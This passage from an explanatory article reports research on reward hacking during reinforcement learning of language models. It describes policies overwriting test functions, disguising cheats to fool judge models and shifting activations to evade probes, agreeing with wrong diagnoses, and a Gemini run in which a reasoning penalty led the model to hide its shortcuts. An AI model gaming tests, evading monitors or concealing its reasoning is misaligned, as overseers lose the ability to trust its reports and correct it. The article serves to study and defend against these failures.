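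Some of these measures also work against outsiders. The network restriction, for example, would block Lai and colleagues' outside-server attack. Ignoring instruction files protects the grading model if a compromised package plants one, though the agent may already have followed it.

### Monitors that watch for cheating

A developer who can't find every flaw in a grader may use a monitor to try to detect cheating and withhold reward for it. Because the monitor then affects the reward, the policy can learn to evade it too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and repeated each experiment ten times.

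In the main environment, the policy solves programming problems and can cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do so in all ten runs. The team then penalized answers that a monitor flagged, but most runs still ended in cheating. One monitor was a judge model that read the answer, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

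With the judge as monitor, the policy learned to make its cheating answers look more legitimate. Among these answers, the share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Against the probe, the policy first used cheats that the probe already missed, and later its activations changed so that the probe scored them lower.

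A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made mistakes at random. These did at least as well as the real monitors, even those that were more accurate at the start, because the policy couldn't learn a pattern in their errors. The same distinction between random and repeatable mistakes appears in the theory of verifier noise.

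The rewards in this environment show why a fairly accurate monitor can work. An answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag costs 3. A cheat earns 3.5, but a 90% accurate monitor flags it nine times in ten, which lowers the average to 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages 1.55, or 1.25 after the monitor wrongly flags one in ten. But if honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, as they did at the start of training, they average 0.8, the same as cheating.

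This fits the finding that easier problems reduce cheating. When the team added easier problems, so that the untrained policy could solve 49% of the set, the policy learned to cheat in 60% of unmonitored runs instead of all of them.

The results also depend on how the developer uses the monitor. Small or rare penalties didn't stop the cheating. Large penalties suppressed it but made evading the monitor the main thing for the policy to learn. With the heaviest penalties, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, with no penalty, kept the policy from changing its activations to fool the probe, but the policy could still use cheats that the probe missed. When the monitor was a judge model, dropping answers had no advantage.

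Stronger judges stayed accurate for longer as the policy trained against them, even though all the judges had similar accuracy before training. Adding a second judge may help less than it seems, because after the policy trained against one judge, accuracy fell by 43% for that judge and by 30% to 34% for three others not used in training.

The team applied these lessons in two other environments, one where the policy earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis and one where it could earn more by filling biographies with invented facts. Using easier problems and a stronger judge with a lower flagging threshold reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and fully suppressed the invented facts. The improved probe did well on the medical task but reduced invented facts by only 9 points. These results all come from one small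 model that wrote no reasoning before its answers.

A monitor for cheating would find none in an answer that repeats a planted false date. It might catch some poisoned tasks if it also checked for harmful content or unusual tool use, though a general safety classifier missed the outside-server attack.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions a shortcut before the model takes it. This makes the reasoning useful to a monitor and tempting to penalize. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

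*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, so someone counting them would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. But solution features associated with it became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew as much as those features did, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

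Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The concern also applies to OpenAI's new requirement to monitor reasoning during training, because monitoring is useful only while the model keeps mentioning what it does. Dropping flagged attempts doesn't fully solve the problem, since attempts that cheat without mentioning it would still earn reward. It is safer to use flagged attempts to find and fix the flaw in the grader, because the fix removes the reward for cheating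 whether or not the model mentions it.
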